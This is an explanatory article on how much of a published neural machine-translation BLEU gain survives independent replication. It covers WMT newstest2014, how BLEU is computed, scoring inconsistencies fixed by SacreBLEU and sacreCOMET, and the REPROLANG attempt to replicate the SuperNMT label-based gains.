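# How much of a published machine-translation benchmark gain survives independent replication

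## What does it mean for a benchmark gain to survive replication?

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on large numbers of sentence pairs to translate text. From about 2014 until large language models took over much of the task in the 2020s, researchers usually measured progress by changing the network or its training, translating a public test set with and without the change, and reporting how far the score rose. The score was nearly always BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a system's output overlaps with a human translation of the same text. A typical claim was a rise of about one point. Another group that builds the same idea from scratch may not see the same rise, and checking this requires deciding what counts as a rise and which baseline to measure it from.

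### WMT and the test sets of 2014

Most of the test sets come from WMT, which ran as a workshop from 2006 to 2015 and has since been the Conference on Machine Translation. Each year the organisers release training data and a set of unseen texts, teams submit translations, and the organisers rank the results. Later papers can use the same material, as the organisers intended. *Findings of the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Buck and colleagues, 2014) lists "common test sets and public training data with published performance numbers" among WMT's main purposes.

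The news test sets are named newstest plus the year. For newstest2014, the organisers took about 1,500 English and about 1,500 German sentences from online news and had professionals translate each group into the other language. They built the English–French set the same way, and each set has 3,003 sentence pairs. About half of the English input in an English-to-German test is therefore translated from German. WMT has since stopped using translated input because it distorts the evaluation, and its 2025 test uses only texts originally written in the source language (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

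The German training data had about 4.5 million sentence pairs, from European Parliament proceedings, a web crawl and news commentary. The French data had about 41 million, of which later papers typically used about 36 million. WMT's 2014 rules, on its *translation task* page, distinguished systems that used only the provided data, so that comparison would be "focused on the methods, not on the data used". WMT also suggested tuning on the 2013 test set during development.

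Researchers came to use the 2014 English–French and English–German test sets largely out of convenience, and then out of habit. Early neural systems were hard to compare. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015) observed that one group had reported only English to French and another only French to English. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, picked the 2014 English–French task because a prepared training set, test set and baseline output were already public. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, tested on newstest2014 for both pairs expressly to match earlier papers. In 2015 WMT's *translation task* switched its French–English material from news to informal user comments, which probably helped to keep the 2014 set in use. By 2019 the choice was conventional,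 and *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), a suite for comparing the speed of machine-learning hardware and software, adopted English–German and newstest2014 BLEU "as is common in translation research".

In 2014 the competition's official ranking came from human judges, who compared the outputs of five anonymous systems at a time. The competition never treated BLEU as decisive, and Bojar and colleagues called automatic measures an imperfect substitute for human judgements. Most papers that reused the test set reported the automatic score without any human evaluation.

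The WMT contest has changed since newstest2014. Most of the 36 entries to WMT25 used large language models. The test texts are now whole documents from several domains, and the organisers pick harder ones where they have enough material. They also choose recent texts to reduce the chance that a system met them in training, a safeguard that newstest2014 lost long ago. The plan for this year's task (WMT, 2026) lists English–German but no longer English–French, relies on human evaluation, and provides no reference translations for many language pairs, so BLEU can't be used for them. One of this year's entries, described in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026), has language models write a pool of candidate translations and then vote on them in pairs. The one-point gains on newstest2014 belong to an earlier form of the contest,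 but the Transformer, which became known for its results on that test set, is the architecture behind most of the language models that replaced the older systems.

### How BLEU turns a translation into a number

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU in 2002. It counts n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, for n from 1 to 4. The precision pₙ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference translation. An n-gram earns credit at most as often as the reference contains it, so a system gains nothing by repeating "the". BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP, which punishes output shorter than the reference:

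BLEU = 100 × BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

Here c is the length of the output in words and r the length of the reference.

Suppose the reference reads "the committee will publish its final report on Monday" and a system produces "the committee will publish the final report Monday". Seven of the output's eight words count as matches, because it uses "the" twice and the reference uses it once, so p₁ = 7/8. Four of the seven word pairs match (p₂ = 4/7), as do two of the six triples (p₃ = 2/6) and one of the five four-word sequences (p₄ = 1/5). The product of these is 1/30, and its fourth root is 0.427. Because the output has eight words and the reference has nine, the brevity penalty is e^(−1/8), or 0.882. Multiplying 0.427 by this penalty gives 0.377, or a BLEU score of 37.7 on the usual 100-point scale.

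Restoring the missing "on" raises the score to 59.7. A sentence with no matching run of four words would score zero, however good it was. Single-sentence BLEU is this erratic because one word can be part of up to ten n-grams. Wu and colleagues used a different measure wherever their training method needed a score for each sentence. On a test set, BLEU adds up the n-gram counts from all 3,003 sentences before dividing, so the jumps largely average out. At that scale, a system would go from 27.3 to 28.4 if it got about 4% more matches at every n-gram length and its output stayed the same length. The score also depends on how the scoring script splits text into words, so two published scores may not be on the same scale.

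### Three kinds of network, and what surrounds them

In nearly all the systems behind these gains, an encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and a decoder produces the translation one word or word fragment at a time, assigning a probability to every entry in its vocabulary at each step.

Recurrent networks process a sentence in order, updating an internal state at each word. Sutskever and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network with a gated memory, to encode the whole source sentence as one fixed-size vector. Later recurrent systems added attention, which lets the decoder use all the source positions and weight them differently for each word it produces. Google's 2016 system had eight recurrent layers in the encoder and eight in the decoder. Training is slow because each step depends on the result of the previous one. A basic English–French model took about six days to train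 on 96 graphics processors.

Convolutional networks compute each position from a small window of neighbours, and during training they can do so for all positions at once. Stacking layers lets each position draw on more words. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Chen, Firat and colleagues (2018) trained an English–German version with thirteen encoder layers and a window of three words, so each position can draw on 27 words.

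*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, which uses no recurrence or convolution. Each position takes a weighted average over the positions in the layer below. The weights depend on how well a learned vector for that position, its query, matches the learned vectors, called keys, for the positions being averaged. A decoder position can use only words already written. The averaging ignores word order, so the model adds a signal for each word's place in the sentence. Training on eight processors took 12 hours for the smaller "base" model and three and a half days for the "big" one.

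A trained network yields probabilities, and a search procedure turns them into a sentence. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial translations, extends each with every possible next word, and discards all but the most probable. The benchmark score depends on the search settings. Sutskever and colleagues combined five networks into an ensemble, which averages its members' word predictions, and scored 33.00 when the search kept one partial translation, 34.50 with two and 34.81 with twelve. Wu and colleagues added a correction for sentence length and a penalty for leaving source words uncovered, which raised the same trained model's score from 30.3 to 31.4 on their development data. Changing only the decoder gained 1.1 points, as much as many papers report for a new architecture.

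Then there is the training recipe, which covers everything besides the architecture that shapes the trained model. For the base Transformer on English–German it included:

- a shared vocabulary of about 37,000 word fragments;
- batches of roughly 25,000 source and 25,000 target tokens;
- the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate that climbs for 4,000 steps and then decays;
- dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the network's activations during training;
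- label smoothing, which discourages the model from putting all its confidence in one word;
- 100,000 training steps.

Each item on such a list could improve results independently of the idea in a paper's title. Chen and colleagues complained that papers under-document the "bag of tricks" that accompanies new architectures, which makes it hard to tell how much of a gain comes from the architecture and how much from the tricks. In principle, many of the tricks would also work on older models.

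### Reproduction and replication

Here, reproduction means rerunning an experiment with the original authors' code and data. Replication means testing the same claim with an independent implementation, possibly with a different architecture or recipe. Other papers use these words differently, so readers have to check what the experimenters did. In *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023) use "training reproducibility" for the exact duplication of a result under identical conditions, and "inferential reproducibility" for reaching similar conclusions from an independent replication or a reanalysis. They note that Drummond had earlier called exact duplication "replicability" and kept "reproducibility" for the broader test, which is nearly the opposite of the usage here.

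The difference matters because a reproduction inherits the original's flaws. If the authors stopped training their baseline too early, rerunning their code will repeat the mistake and reproduce the full gain. A successful reproduction shows that the published number was not a typing error and that the code does what the paper describes. But Hagmann and colleagues argue that it supports conclusions only about one training configuration on one test set. Papers usually claim more. "Our attention mechanism improves translation" is a claim about a method, so it should hold in someone else's code.

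Replication tests that broader claim, but is harder to interpret when it fails. The idea may not work outside its original setting, or the second team may have missed a detail that the paper never mentioned, which is plausible if Chen and colleagues are right about documentation. Running the authors' code alongside the new implementation helps to separate the two explanations. If the authors haven't released their code, the ambiguity usually remains.

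### A gain over what?

Measuring how much of a gain survives requires first specifying which gain. Papers report at least three, often in the same table: the gain over a baseline the authors trained themselves without the proposed change, the gain over a score copied from another paper, and the gain over the previous best system.

*Look-ahead Attention for Generation in Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports the scores needed to calculate all three gains. Its English–German system scored 20.36, compared with 19.84 for its own baseline, a copied score of 19.00 for an earlier attention model, and 20.60 for the strongest earlier system in the table. Readers can make the same comparisons for the Transformer paper's big model, which scored 28.4, if they treat the paper's base model as the baseline, the convolutional model's score as the copied score, and an ensemble of convolutional models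 as the previous best.

| System | Over own baseline | Over a copied score | Over the best earlier system listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Look-ahead Attention for Generation in Neural Machine Translation*, 20.36 | +0.52 | +1.36 | −0.24 |
| Vaswani and colleagues, big model, 28.4 | +1.1 | +3.2 | +2.0 |

Only the own-baseline figure comes close to isolating the effect of a change, and only if nothing else differs between the two systems. In the Transformer's case, the big model is both larger and trained for three times as many steps. A copied score also reflects another laboratory's data preparation, training budget and scoring script. The comparison with the best earlier system has the same problems, and it also depends on which systems the paper lists. Google's recurrent model had reached 24.61 on the same test set in 2016, and including it would increase the look-ahead system's deficit from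 0.24 to more than four points.

Comparing a new system with a baseline score copied from another paper can be misleading. *Accelerating Neural Transformer via an Average Attention Network* (2018) proposed a variant of the Transformer meant to run faster. On newstest2014, the variant scored 26.31 and the paper's own Transformer baseline scored 26.37, effectively a tie and a good result for a method that aims at speed. Vaswani and colleagues had published 27.3 for their base model. Compared with that score, the variant would seem a full point worse, but nearly all of that difference is between the two teams' versions of the Transformer.

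Gains over one's own baseline also have a weakness, because they depend on how good the baseline is. *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) built up its English–German system step by step. Reversing the word order of the source sentence added 1.3 points, dropout another 1.4, and attention a further 2.8. The two simpler techniques together added almost as much as attention, the paper's main subject. If the baseline had omitted them and only the final system had used them, the gain credited to attention would have nearly doubled, with every score in the table still correct.

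### The surviving share

The surviving share puts a replication's outcome in one number:

surviving share = gain found in the replication ÷ gain first reported

To compare a published gain with a replicated one, each team must measure its gain over a baseline it trained itself. Suppose a paper reports 27.3 for its baseline and 28.4 for its new system, a gain of 1.1. (These scores match those of the base and big Transformer only by coincidence.) A second team builds both systems with its own code and recipe and gets 27.9 and 28.3, a gain of 0.4. The share of the published gain that survives is 0.4 ÷ 1.1, or 36%.

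The gain shrank by 0.7 points in this replication, although the final score of 28.3 is so close to the published 28.4 that the final scores alone would suggest success. The slightly lower final score accounts for 0.1 of the lost points and the better baseline for 0.6. The second team's recipe thus delivered more than half of the published improvement without the published idea. Conversely, a team with less computing power might score 26.4 without the idea and 27.5 with it, which would reproduce the whole gain despite a final score almost a point below the published one. A share above 100% means that the idea helped more in its new setting, and a negative share means that it lowered the score there.

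The share of a gain that survives replication depends on which baseline the original gain is measured against. If someone replicated the look-ahead system and found a gain of 0.5 over their own baseline, that would be 96% of the original gain over its own baseline, but 37% of the original gain over the copied score. The share is meaningless when the comparison is with the best earlier system listed, because the original gain over that system was negative.

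The share is unstable when the reported gain is small, because the reported gain is the denominator. Scores rounded to one decimal place can each be off by 0.05, so the difference between two of them can be off by 0.1. From rounding alone, the true share in the example above could be anywhere from 25% to 50%. For a reported gain of 0.3 and a replicated gain of 0.2, the nominal share is 67%, but the true share could be anywhere from 25% to 150%.

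Chance differences between training runs are larger than rounding errors. When Wu and colleagues trained eight copies of one English–French model, the best scored 0.42 above the average. If e₁ is the standard error of the first gain G, e₂ that of the replicated gain, and s the surviving share, and if the two errors are independent, then to a first approximation

standard error of s ≈ √(e₂² + s²e₁²) ÷ G

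If each gain has an error of 0.3 points, a figure chosen only for illustration, the share in the invented example is 36% ± 29 percentage points. If the first gain were only 0.3 points, with the same share and errors, the margin would grow to 106 percentage points. The approximation is no longer valid at that point, because a first gain no bigger than its own error might really be zero, which would leave the share undefined.

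A surviving share should be reported with the two BLEU gains used to calculate it, and averaging shares across papers is a bad idea. Suppose one idea gained 2.0 points originally and 1.6 in replication, while another went from 0.2 to −0.2. The shares are 80% and −100%, so their average is −10%, as if replication had turned an overall gain into a loss. Dividing the total replicated gain of 1.4 points by the total original gain of 2.2 gives 64%, which is much closer to what happened.

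## Are two published BLEU scores measured in the same way?

Authors often compute BLEU in different ways, and the choice can change a score by as much as the gains they report. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored the output of one anonymised online translation service from WMT's 2017 competition under several common configurations. From German into English, the same translations scored 31.2 under one configuration and 33.0 under another. Researchers who copied the lower figure as their baseline and presented the higher one as their own result would report a gain of 1.8 points for an unchanged system. Across the twelve translation directions Post tested, the highest and lowest scores differed by an average of about one point, which is the size of a typical published gain.

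### From raw text to a score

BLEU counts matching runs of words, so the score depends on how the text is split into words, a step called tokenisation. A program that splits text only at spaces treats "Monday." as one word, while most tokenisers separate the full stop. The earlier example about the committee's final report scored 37.7. If we add a full stop to both the output and the reference, the score stays the same when the full stop remains attached to "Monday". When the tokeniser splits it off, the share of matching single words and pairs rises, but the share of matching longer runs falls, and the score drops to 36.1. Tokenisers also differ in how they treat harder cases, such as hyphens and apostrophes.

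BLEU scores also depend on casing. Cased BLEU treats "The" and "the" as different words. Lowercasing both the output and the reference removes capitalisation differences, so it can only add matches. In Post's tests, lowercasing raised scores by 0.5 or 0.6 points from English into German and by 1.2 or 1.3 from German into English.

Some researchers also normalise punctuation, replacing variants such as curly quotation marks with a standard form. This raises the score of a system whose punctuation style differs from the reference translator's, but has little effect if the styles already match.

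Papers on English–German also tend to split hyphenated compounds, so that "rich-text" becomes two words. Splitting gives partial credit. If the reference has "rich-text" and the system writes "plain-text", the whole compounds don't match, but the split versions share the word "text". Post found that splitting raised BLEU by 0.3 points for translation into German and 0.5 for translation into English. The 2015 attention paper that built up its English–German system step by step used this method, but according to Post, the only disclosure was on the project's web page.

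These effects can add up. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) took two strong entries to WMT's 2020 competition and processed both the output and the reference in ways researchers commonly use. The translations themselves stayed the same.

| Processing before scoring | Chinese–English | Japanese–English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6 | 25.5 |
| Lowercasing | 38.2 | 26.9 |
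| Punctuation normalisation | 37.8 | 25.5 |
| Tokenisation | 37.1 | 26.7 |
| Tokenisation and punctuation normalisation | 38.5 | 26.8 |
| The same, with more aggressive tokenisation | 39.5 | 27.8 |

The Chinese–English score varies by 2.9 points depending on the processing. In the competition, the five highest BLEU scores ranged from 35.9 to 36.9, and this entry tied for third. With the processing that gives the highest score, it would have appeared to beat the leader by 2.6 points.

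Readers can't correct for all this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the effects vary too much. Normalising punctuation added 1.2 points to the Chinese–English score and nothing to the Japanese–English one. An effect can also change direction between language pairs. WMT's official tokenisation raised Post's German–English score by 1.8 points and lowered the English–Russian one by 1.3, compared with a tokeniser that many researchers ran themselves. *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020), a guide for researchers, includes a classroom example in which scoring text that the user had already tokenised gave about three points more than the standard procedure.

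### Who prepares the reference

Papers often label their scores "tokenised" or "detokenised" BLEU, which is confusing because every BLEU calculation tokenises the text. For "tokenised" BLEU, the researchers run their own tokeniser over the output and the reference, then give the result to a simple counting script. For "detokenised" BLEU, they submit ordinary text and the scoring program applies its own built-in rules, as WMT's official script does. Post argues that only detokenised scores can be compared across papers, since two scores are comparable only when the reference has been processed identically.

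Researchers who process the reference themselves can also inflate their scores by accident. Early neural systems had limited vocabularies, so researchers replaced rare words in the training data with a placeholder meaning "unknown". If they process the reference the same way, the system gets credit for producing the placeholder where the human translator wrote a real word. When Post simulated this mistake, the English–Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. He also reports that an early version of his own workflow altered the reference and shifted scores by half a point. Schmidt, Pires and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, later traced inflated scores to placeholders in the reference. Inconsistent scoring moved results in non-autoregressive translation by up to 1.7 points.

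Readers usually can't tell how a published BLEU score was computed. Post could not fully identify the configuration for four of the seven influential papers he examined, including those on Google's 2016 system and the Transformer. For those two, he could tell that the authors had processed the reference themselves, but not whether they had lowercased it. Lowercasing changed the score by about half a point in his English–German test. That is far too little to explain the big Transformer's 3.2-point lead over the convolutional score that its authors copied, but it would account for half of a one-point gain.

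Gains over a baseline that the authors trained themselves are much more reliable, because both scores go through the same processing. The most generous processing in the table above raised the Chinese–English score by 8%. If it raised two systems' scores in the same proportion, a gain of 1.0 would become 1.08. The surviving share, which uses only gains of this kind, should therefore change little when the original team and the replicators score differently. The main exception is a method that improves something the processing hides, such as capitalisation when the text is lowercased.

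### What SacreBLEU fixes

Post took his remedy from research on parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence grammar. Parsing researchers had been able to compare scores across papers for decades because they all used the same scoring program and settings file. Machine translation had several scoring scripts, and a popular one from the Moses translation toolkit left tokenisation to the user. Since October 2017 that script has printed a warning that its scores depend on the tokeniser and that other groups probably can't reproduce them.

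Post's own tool, SacreBLEU, takes ordinary detokenised output, applies WMT's tokenisation and produces the same scores as WMT's official script. It also downloads the standard test sets, so researchers never have to handle the reference at all. Finally, it prints a line of settings, called a signature, which authors can paste into their papers. An example in the documentation of sacreBLEU reads:

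`nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|version:2.0.0`

The first field gives the number of reference translations. A second reference gives the output more chances to match, and in one of Post's examples it raised an English–Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25. "Mixed" case means that matching is case-sensitive. The "eff" field shows whether an adjustment for very short texts was used, "13a" is WMT's standard tokenisation, and "exp" is the method for handling n-gram lengths with no matches, which rarely matters on a full test set. The last field gives the software version.

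The signatures in Post's 2018 paper also included the language pair and the test set. The newer example includes neither, although it comes from a run on a specific WMT test set, so authors have to state the test set separately. This matters for newstest2014 because its English–German set has two versions. The organisers removed about 10% of the sentences after finding problems during the competition, which left 2,737, and later released a corrected set of about 3,000. In SacreBLEU, "wmt14" selects the shorter version and "wmt14/full" the longer one. Two papers could therefore print identical signatures in the newer format even though their scores come from different sets of sentences.

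A signature also doesn't show what researchers did to the text before scoring it. Marie and colleagues computed all the scores in the table above with SacreBLEU, using text they had already processed. The signature is a safeguard only if researchers leave the reference unaltered.

The tool has also gained more options. The documentation for Lightning AI's *Sacre BLEU Score*, a version for a popular machine-learning library, lists nine tokenisation settings. Some are needed because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, but others are a matter of preference. Language Weaver, a translation company, uses a setting called "international" because it agrees slightly better with human judgements. That is reasonable for comparing the company's own systems, but the results can't be compared with scores that use WMT's standard. *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* argues that standardisation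 matters more than linguistic accuracy in a tokeniser used for evaluation.

### How common the problem was by 2020

To find out how often papers made unsafe comparisons, Marie and colleagues searched the proceedings of the main computational-linguistics conferences from 2010 to 2020 for titles containing "MT" or "translation". They kept the 769 papers that compared the translation quality of at least two systems and recorded six things about each by hand:

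- which automatic metrics the authors used;
- whether they also had people judge the translations;
- whether they tested the statistical significance of score differences;
- whether they compared their results with scores copied from earlier papers;
- whether they used SacreBLEU;
- if they copied scores, whether all the systems compared had used exactly the same processed data for training, validation and testing.

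BLEU appeared in 98.8% of the papers. Copying scores was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020 did it, and not all of those papers used SacreBLEU. In the same two years, 38.5% of papers claimed that a method was superior based on comparing systems with different data, and 17.4% (38 of 218) had all the faults: they relied on BLEU alone, ran no significance test, copied at least some of the scores, did not use SacreBLEU and compared systems with different data.

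Marie and colleagues checked the data only in papers that copied scores, so the first two percentages suggest that almost all of those papers also compared systems with different data. Differences in data alone can change BLEU by several points, as happened when Marie and colleagues discarded long sentences from the training data, a routine step that papers rarely mention.

These figures count the papers that took a risk, and some of those papers' conclusions may well be correct. The coding was also coarse. The team recorded a practice as absent if a paper did not mention it, which could understate both the use of SacreBLEU and the copying of scores. They counted a paper as using SacreBLEU even if only one of its systems was scored with it. The sample also leaves out the machine-learning conferences, where both the 2014 sequence-to-sequence paper and the Transformer paper appeared.

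Marie and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist, with one point for each "yes":

1. Do the authors use a metric that agrees better with human judgement than BLEU does, or a human evaluation?
2. Do they test statistical significance?
3. Did they compute all the scores themselves or, if they copied some, did a tool such as SacreBLEU guarantee that the scores are comparable?
4. If they claim that a method is better regardless of the data, did all the systems use exactly the same processed data? (A paper that makes no such claim gets the point automatically.)

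By this measure, evaluation got worse over the decade. Researchers can earn the third and fourth points together by training their own baseline on the same data, which takes more computing time than copying a number. A full score still wouldn't make a gain reliable, because the checklist doesn't cover how good the baseline is. According to the paper that proposed the checklist, following it guarantees a better evaluation but not a flawless one.

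### Practice since the survey

The closest thing to an update is an appendix to Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, which examined 345 machine-translation papers from two of the same conferences between 2020 and 2023. BLEU again appeared in 98.8% of papers, while only 10.4% reported COMET, the most common learned metric. SacreBLEU had become much more common, with references in 183 papers (53%). For another 122 papers, Cavalin and colleagues could not tell how BLEU was computed.

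That is an improvement on 2019 and 2020, although its size is uncertain. A reference to SacreBLEU is weaker evidence than a printed signature. The appendix also has no figures on copied scores or mismatched data, the more serious faults the earlier survey found.

Neither count extends to 2025 or 2026, so for those years there are only individual examples. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) gives full SacreBLEU signatures and significance tests. It also lists scores for NLLB, an older specialised translation model, but describes them as context rather than a directly comparable baseline, because the systems it studies are language models that translate from a few examples in the prompt. A thesis from the same year, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026), uses SacreBLEU by default,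 but states that BLEU was the primary metric in virtually all papers until recently. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) describes COMET as now the dominant metric for ranking systems. If these works are typical, researchers largely standardised BLEU just as they were moving to other metrics.

### Learned metrics have settings too

COMET is a neural network built from a multilingual language model and trained on human ratings of translations. It predicts a rating from the source sentence, the system's output and usually a reference translation. Scores for the versions discussed here run roughly from 0 to 1. Users don't have to choose a tokeniser, but other COMET settings affect the score.

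COMET scores also depend on the software version. Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, scored one system's WMT 2023 translations with the same trained COMET model under two versions of the COMET package. From the older version to the newer one, the English–German score rose from 0.796 to 0.837, while the English–Chinese score fell from 0.911 to 0.862. Researchers could install the older version without noticing, because the normal installation command picks it on computers with an outdated release of Python. As with BLEU tokenisation, the direction of the error depends on the language pair, so no fixed correction works.

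Numerical precision can do more damage. Storing the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 made no meaningful difference and saved time on graphics processors. An 8-bit version, which some researchers might use to save memory, raised the English–German average from 0.822 to 0.852. At full precision, COMET put 88.5% of pairs of English–German systems in the same order as human judges did, but at 8 bits the figure fell to 38.5%, which is worse than chance. An unusual BLEU setting mostly leaves comparisons within a single paper valid, whereas 8-bit COMET scores would be worthless even for comparing a new system with the paper's own baseline.

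"COMET" is also the name of a family of models, and each model's scale depends on the human ratings it was trained on. Zouhar and colleagues retrained one model without the worst-rated quarter of its English–German examples, and its average score for the same set of German translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. A paper therefore has to name the model it used. Of the 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 that Zouhar and colleagues examined, at least 50 (12%) reported COMET scores without doing so.

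They responded with sacreCOMET, a tool modelled on SacreBLEU. Its signature lists the Python and COMET versions, the numerical precision and the model name. It is unclear whether authors have adopted it widely, and *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* still listed comparing scores across papers as one of the field's problems in late 2025. Anyone replicating a gain in COMET would do better to obtain the original systems' translations and rescore them alongside the new ones. This also works for BLEU and removes every difference described here except those in the translations themselves.

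## What have direct attempts to repeat published results found?

When two teams score translations in the same way, any remaining difference must come from their systems. The most direct way to check a published gain is to rebuild the paper's systems, but few researchers have done this for neural machine translation. The best-documented attempt was an entry in REPROLANG 2020, a contest in repeating published research on language processing, but the team did not get far enough to measure the gain.

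### A gain from labelling words

In *SuperNMT*, Vanmassenhove and Way (2018) tested whether labels on the source words help a neural system translate from English into French and German. Some of the labels, called supersenses, are broad categories of meaning, 26 for nouns and 15 for verbs. "Faith" gets the label COGNITION, for example, and "governments" gets GROUP. Others, called syntactic supertags, describe how a word combines with its neighbours. The supertag for "is" in "it is a modern form of colonialism" marks it as needing a noun phrase on each side. The network learns a vector for each label and joins it to the vector for the word. If preprocessing splits a word into fragments, every fragment gets the word's label.

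Vanmassenhove and Way used the open-source toolkit Nematus to train recurrent networks on a million sentence pairs from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. They measured BLEU every 10,000 training steps and reported each system's best score.

| Labels | English–French, newstest2013 | English–German, Europarl |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.54 | 22.32 |
| Syntactic supertags | 23.03 | 22.47 |
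| Supersenses | 22.86 | 22.51 |
| Both | 23.21 | 22.85 |

The researchers gained 0.67 and 0.53 points over their own baseline but left significance tests for future work. They also seem to have picked the best training step by its score on the test set, which would raise every score in the table somewhat by chance.

### Rebuilding the systems in OpenNMT

In *The Learnability of the Annotated Input in NMT*, Ballier, Amari and colleagues (2020) tried to repeat these results with OpenNMT, a different open-source toolkit. They did not contact the original authors before submitting their entry because they thought the contest tested what the original paper made explicit.

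Ballier and colleagues immediately had trouble reconstructing the test data. Vanmassenhove and Way had described it as 5,000 sentences "extracted from Europarl and the newstest2013", which could mean 5,000 in total or 5,000 from each source. Ballier and colleagues assumed 5,000 from each. The Europarl test sets they found had only 2,000 sentences, so they assembled a larger one from the test sets of three competitions held between 2005 and 2007. They were also unsure whether they had the right version of newstest2013.

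The original paper came without code, so Ballier and colleagues had to work out the label format from its example sentences. They regenerated those examples, but none had both kinds of label, the configuration behind the headline gains, and they doubted that they could have rebuilt that training data correctly.

The replicators also ran out of time. The program that assigns supersenses handled about ten words a second, so a million sentences of 25 words each would take roughly a month. The job crashed their machine, and by the time they fixed this by splitting the data into smaller files, it was too late to train the combined systems. The syntactic program labelled 578,865 sentences in 19 hours, but technical problems kept them from training on the result before the deadline. They mainly compared ordinary text with text split into word fragments, which was the original paper's baseline.

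Ballier and colleagues also trained a smaller network, with a hidden size of 500 compared with the original's vector dimension of 1,024. This may have been an accident, because their table of equivalent settings matches the original's vector dimension with an OpenNMT option for the size of label vectors. They quote a vocabulary of 45,000 and word vectors of size 500 from the original, but the published version gives 35,000 and 700, so they may have worked from a different version.

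The replicators' BLEU scores were lower than the original ones. They plotted the scores but did not tabulate them, and attributed the shortfall mainly to words missing from the system's vocabulary. The comparison is shaky because they were unsure whether the original scores covered one translation direction or averaged two, so they chose to average their own.

These results are not evidence against the original claim that labels raise the score by about half a point, because Ballier and colleagues never compared a labelled system with an unlabelled one under the intended conditions. Without that comparison, the share of the gain that survived can't be calculated. The lower baseline is weak evidence of how much the labels would have added, and the smaller network and uncertain test set could easily account for the shortfall. The change of toolkit is a less likely cause. In *OpenNMT*, Klein,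 Kim and colleagues (2018) trained the same small network in both toolkits, and OpenNMT scored 1.1 points higher than Nematus, though they had developed OpenNMT themselves.

The attempt does show that a competent team could not rebuild the experiment from the published description. Ballier and colleagues rated the difficulty 4 out of 5, but said 2 would have been more accurate with the data Vanmassenhove sent them after the submission phase. Even a complete replication might have settled little if it had trained each system only once, because chance differences like those among Google's eight copies of one model could account for much of a 0.67-point gain.

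### The rest of REPROLANG

*A Shared Task of a New, Collaborative Type to foster Reproducibility* (Branco, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to reproduce published results. The organisers gathered 20 candidate papers, 12 offered by their authors and eight by invitation, and chose 11 as targets. They received 18 entries and discarded seven for formal faults, such as missing software. The remaining 11 entries covered seven of the target papers. The organisers ran the submitted software themselves, then ran it again with altered test files, because unchanged results could mean that the entrants had written the published numbers into the code.

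The LREC 2020 list *reprolang accepted papers* has only one entry on machine translation, by Ballier and colleagues. The most closely related entries are two on matching word vectors across languages and one on text simplification, which uses translation software to turn English into simpler English. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (Belz, Shimorina and colleagues, 2021) summarises the outcomes. One of the word-vector teams matched two of the original's eight main scores exactly and came within 0.3 points on the other six. Both teams found that the method did worse, or failed, on more distant language pairs such as English and Estonian. In the simplification entry, one automatic score was higher than the original and the other was lower, while both human ratings were lower.

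Branco and colleagues judged that the target papers had generally posed no special problems. This is encouraging, but the sample was favourable because all the original authors had agreed to take part. The organisers also concluded that partial reproductions don't help to assess a paper and that future contests should reject them, a rule that would probably have left this contest with no translation entry.

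### How often do scores match exactly?

Belz and colleagues looked for every paper on repeating results in language processing. They extracted 549 scores from 34 pairs of studies, in which the second study tried to reproduce the first study's scores under the same conditions. In 36 cases the attempt produced no score, for example because the code didn't run. Of the other 513 reproduced scores, 77 matched the original exactly, 258 were worse and 178 were better.

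The review puts the share of exact matches at 14.03%, a figure that later papers often repeat. This is 77 of all 549 attempts, although the review's conclusion describes it as a share of the 513 that produced a score, which would be 15.0%. *AllSummedUp* (Herserant and Guigue, 2025), a study of metrics for automatic summaries, cites 14.03% as the rate at which exact reproductions succeed. This is literally correct but easy to misread, because even a difference in the last decimal place counts as a failure.

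The average also combines very different results. One study in the review, by Wieling and colleagues, reran experiments from ten papers that had code and data available, asking the original authors for help when necessary. It produced 60 of the 77 exact matches, from 120 attempts. All the other studies together matched 17 scores in 429 attempts, or 4%. About a third of the 549 attempts concern a single paper on grading essays, which four REPROLANG teams tried to reproduce. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to the result for a typical paper.

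Among the scores that didn't match, about three-fifths differed from the original by more than 1% and about a quarter by more than 5%. For a BLEU score of 27.3, those thresholds are 0.27 and 1.4 points. If translation scores differed by similar percentages, about a quarter of the non-matching ones would be off by more than the typical gain. But the review has almost no data on translation. Its one machine-translation entry is a pre-neural paper from 2011, and Wieling and colleagues couldn't get its scripts to work.

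Belz and colleagues could not explain why reproductions under supposedly identical conditions came out worse more often than better. The pattern could arise because authors tend to publish their better runs. They also warn against counting a lower score against the original work, because reproducers can rarely recreate the conditions exactly.

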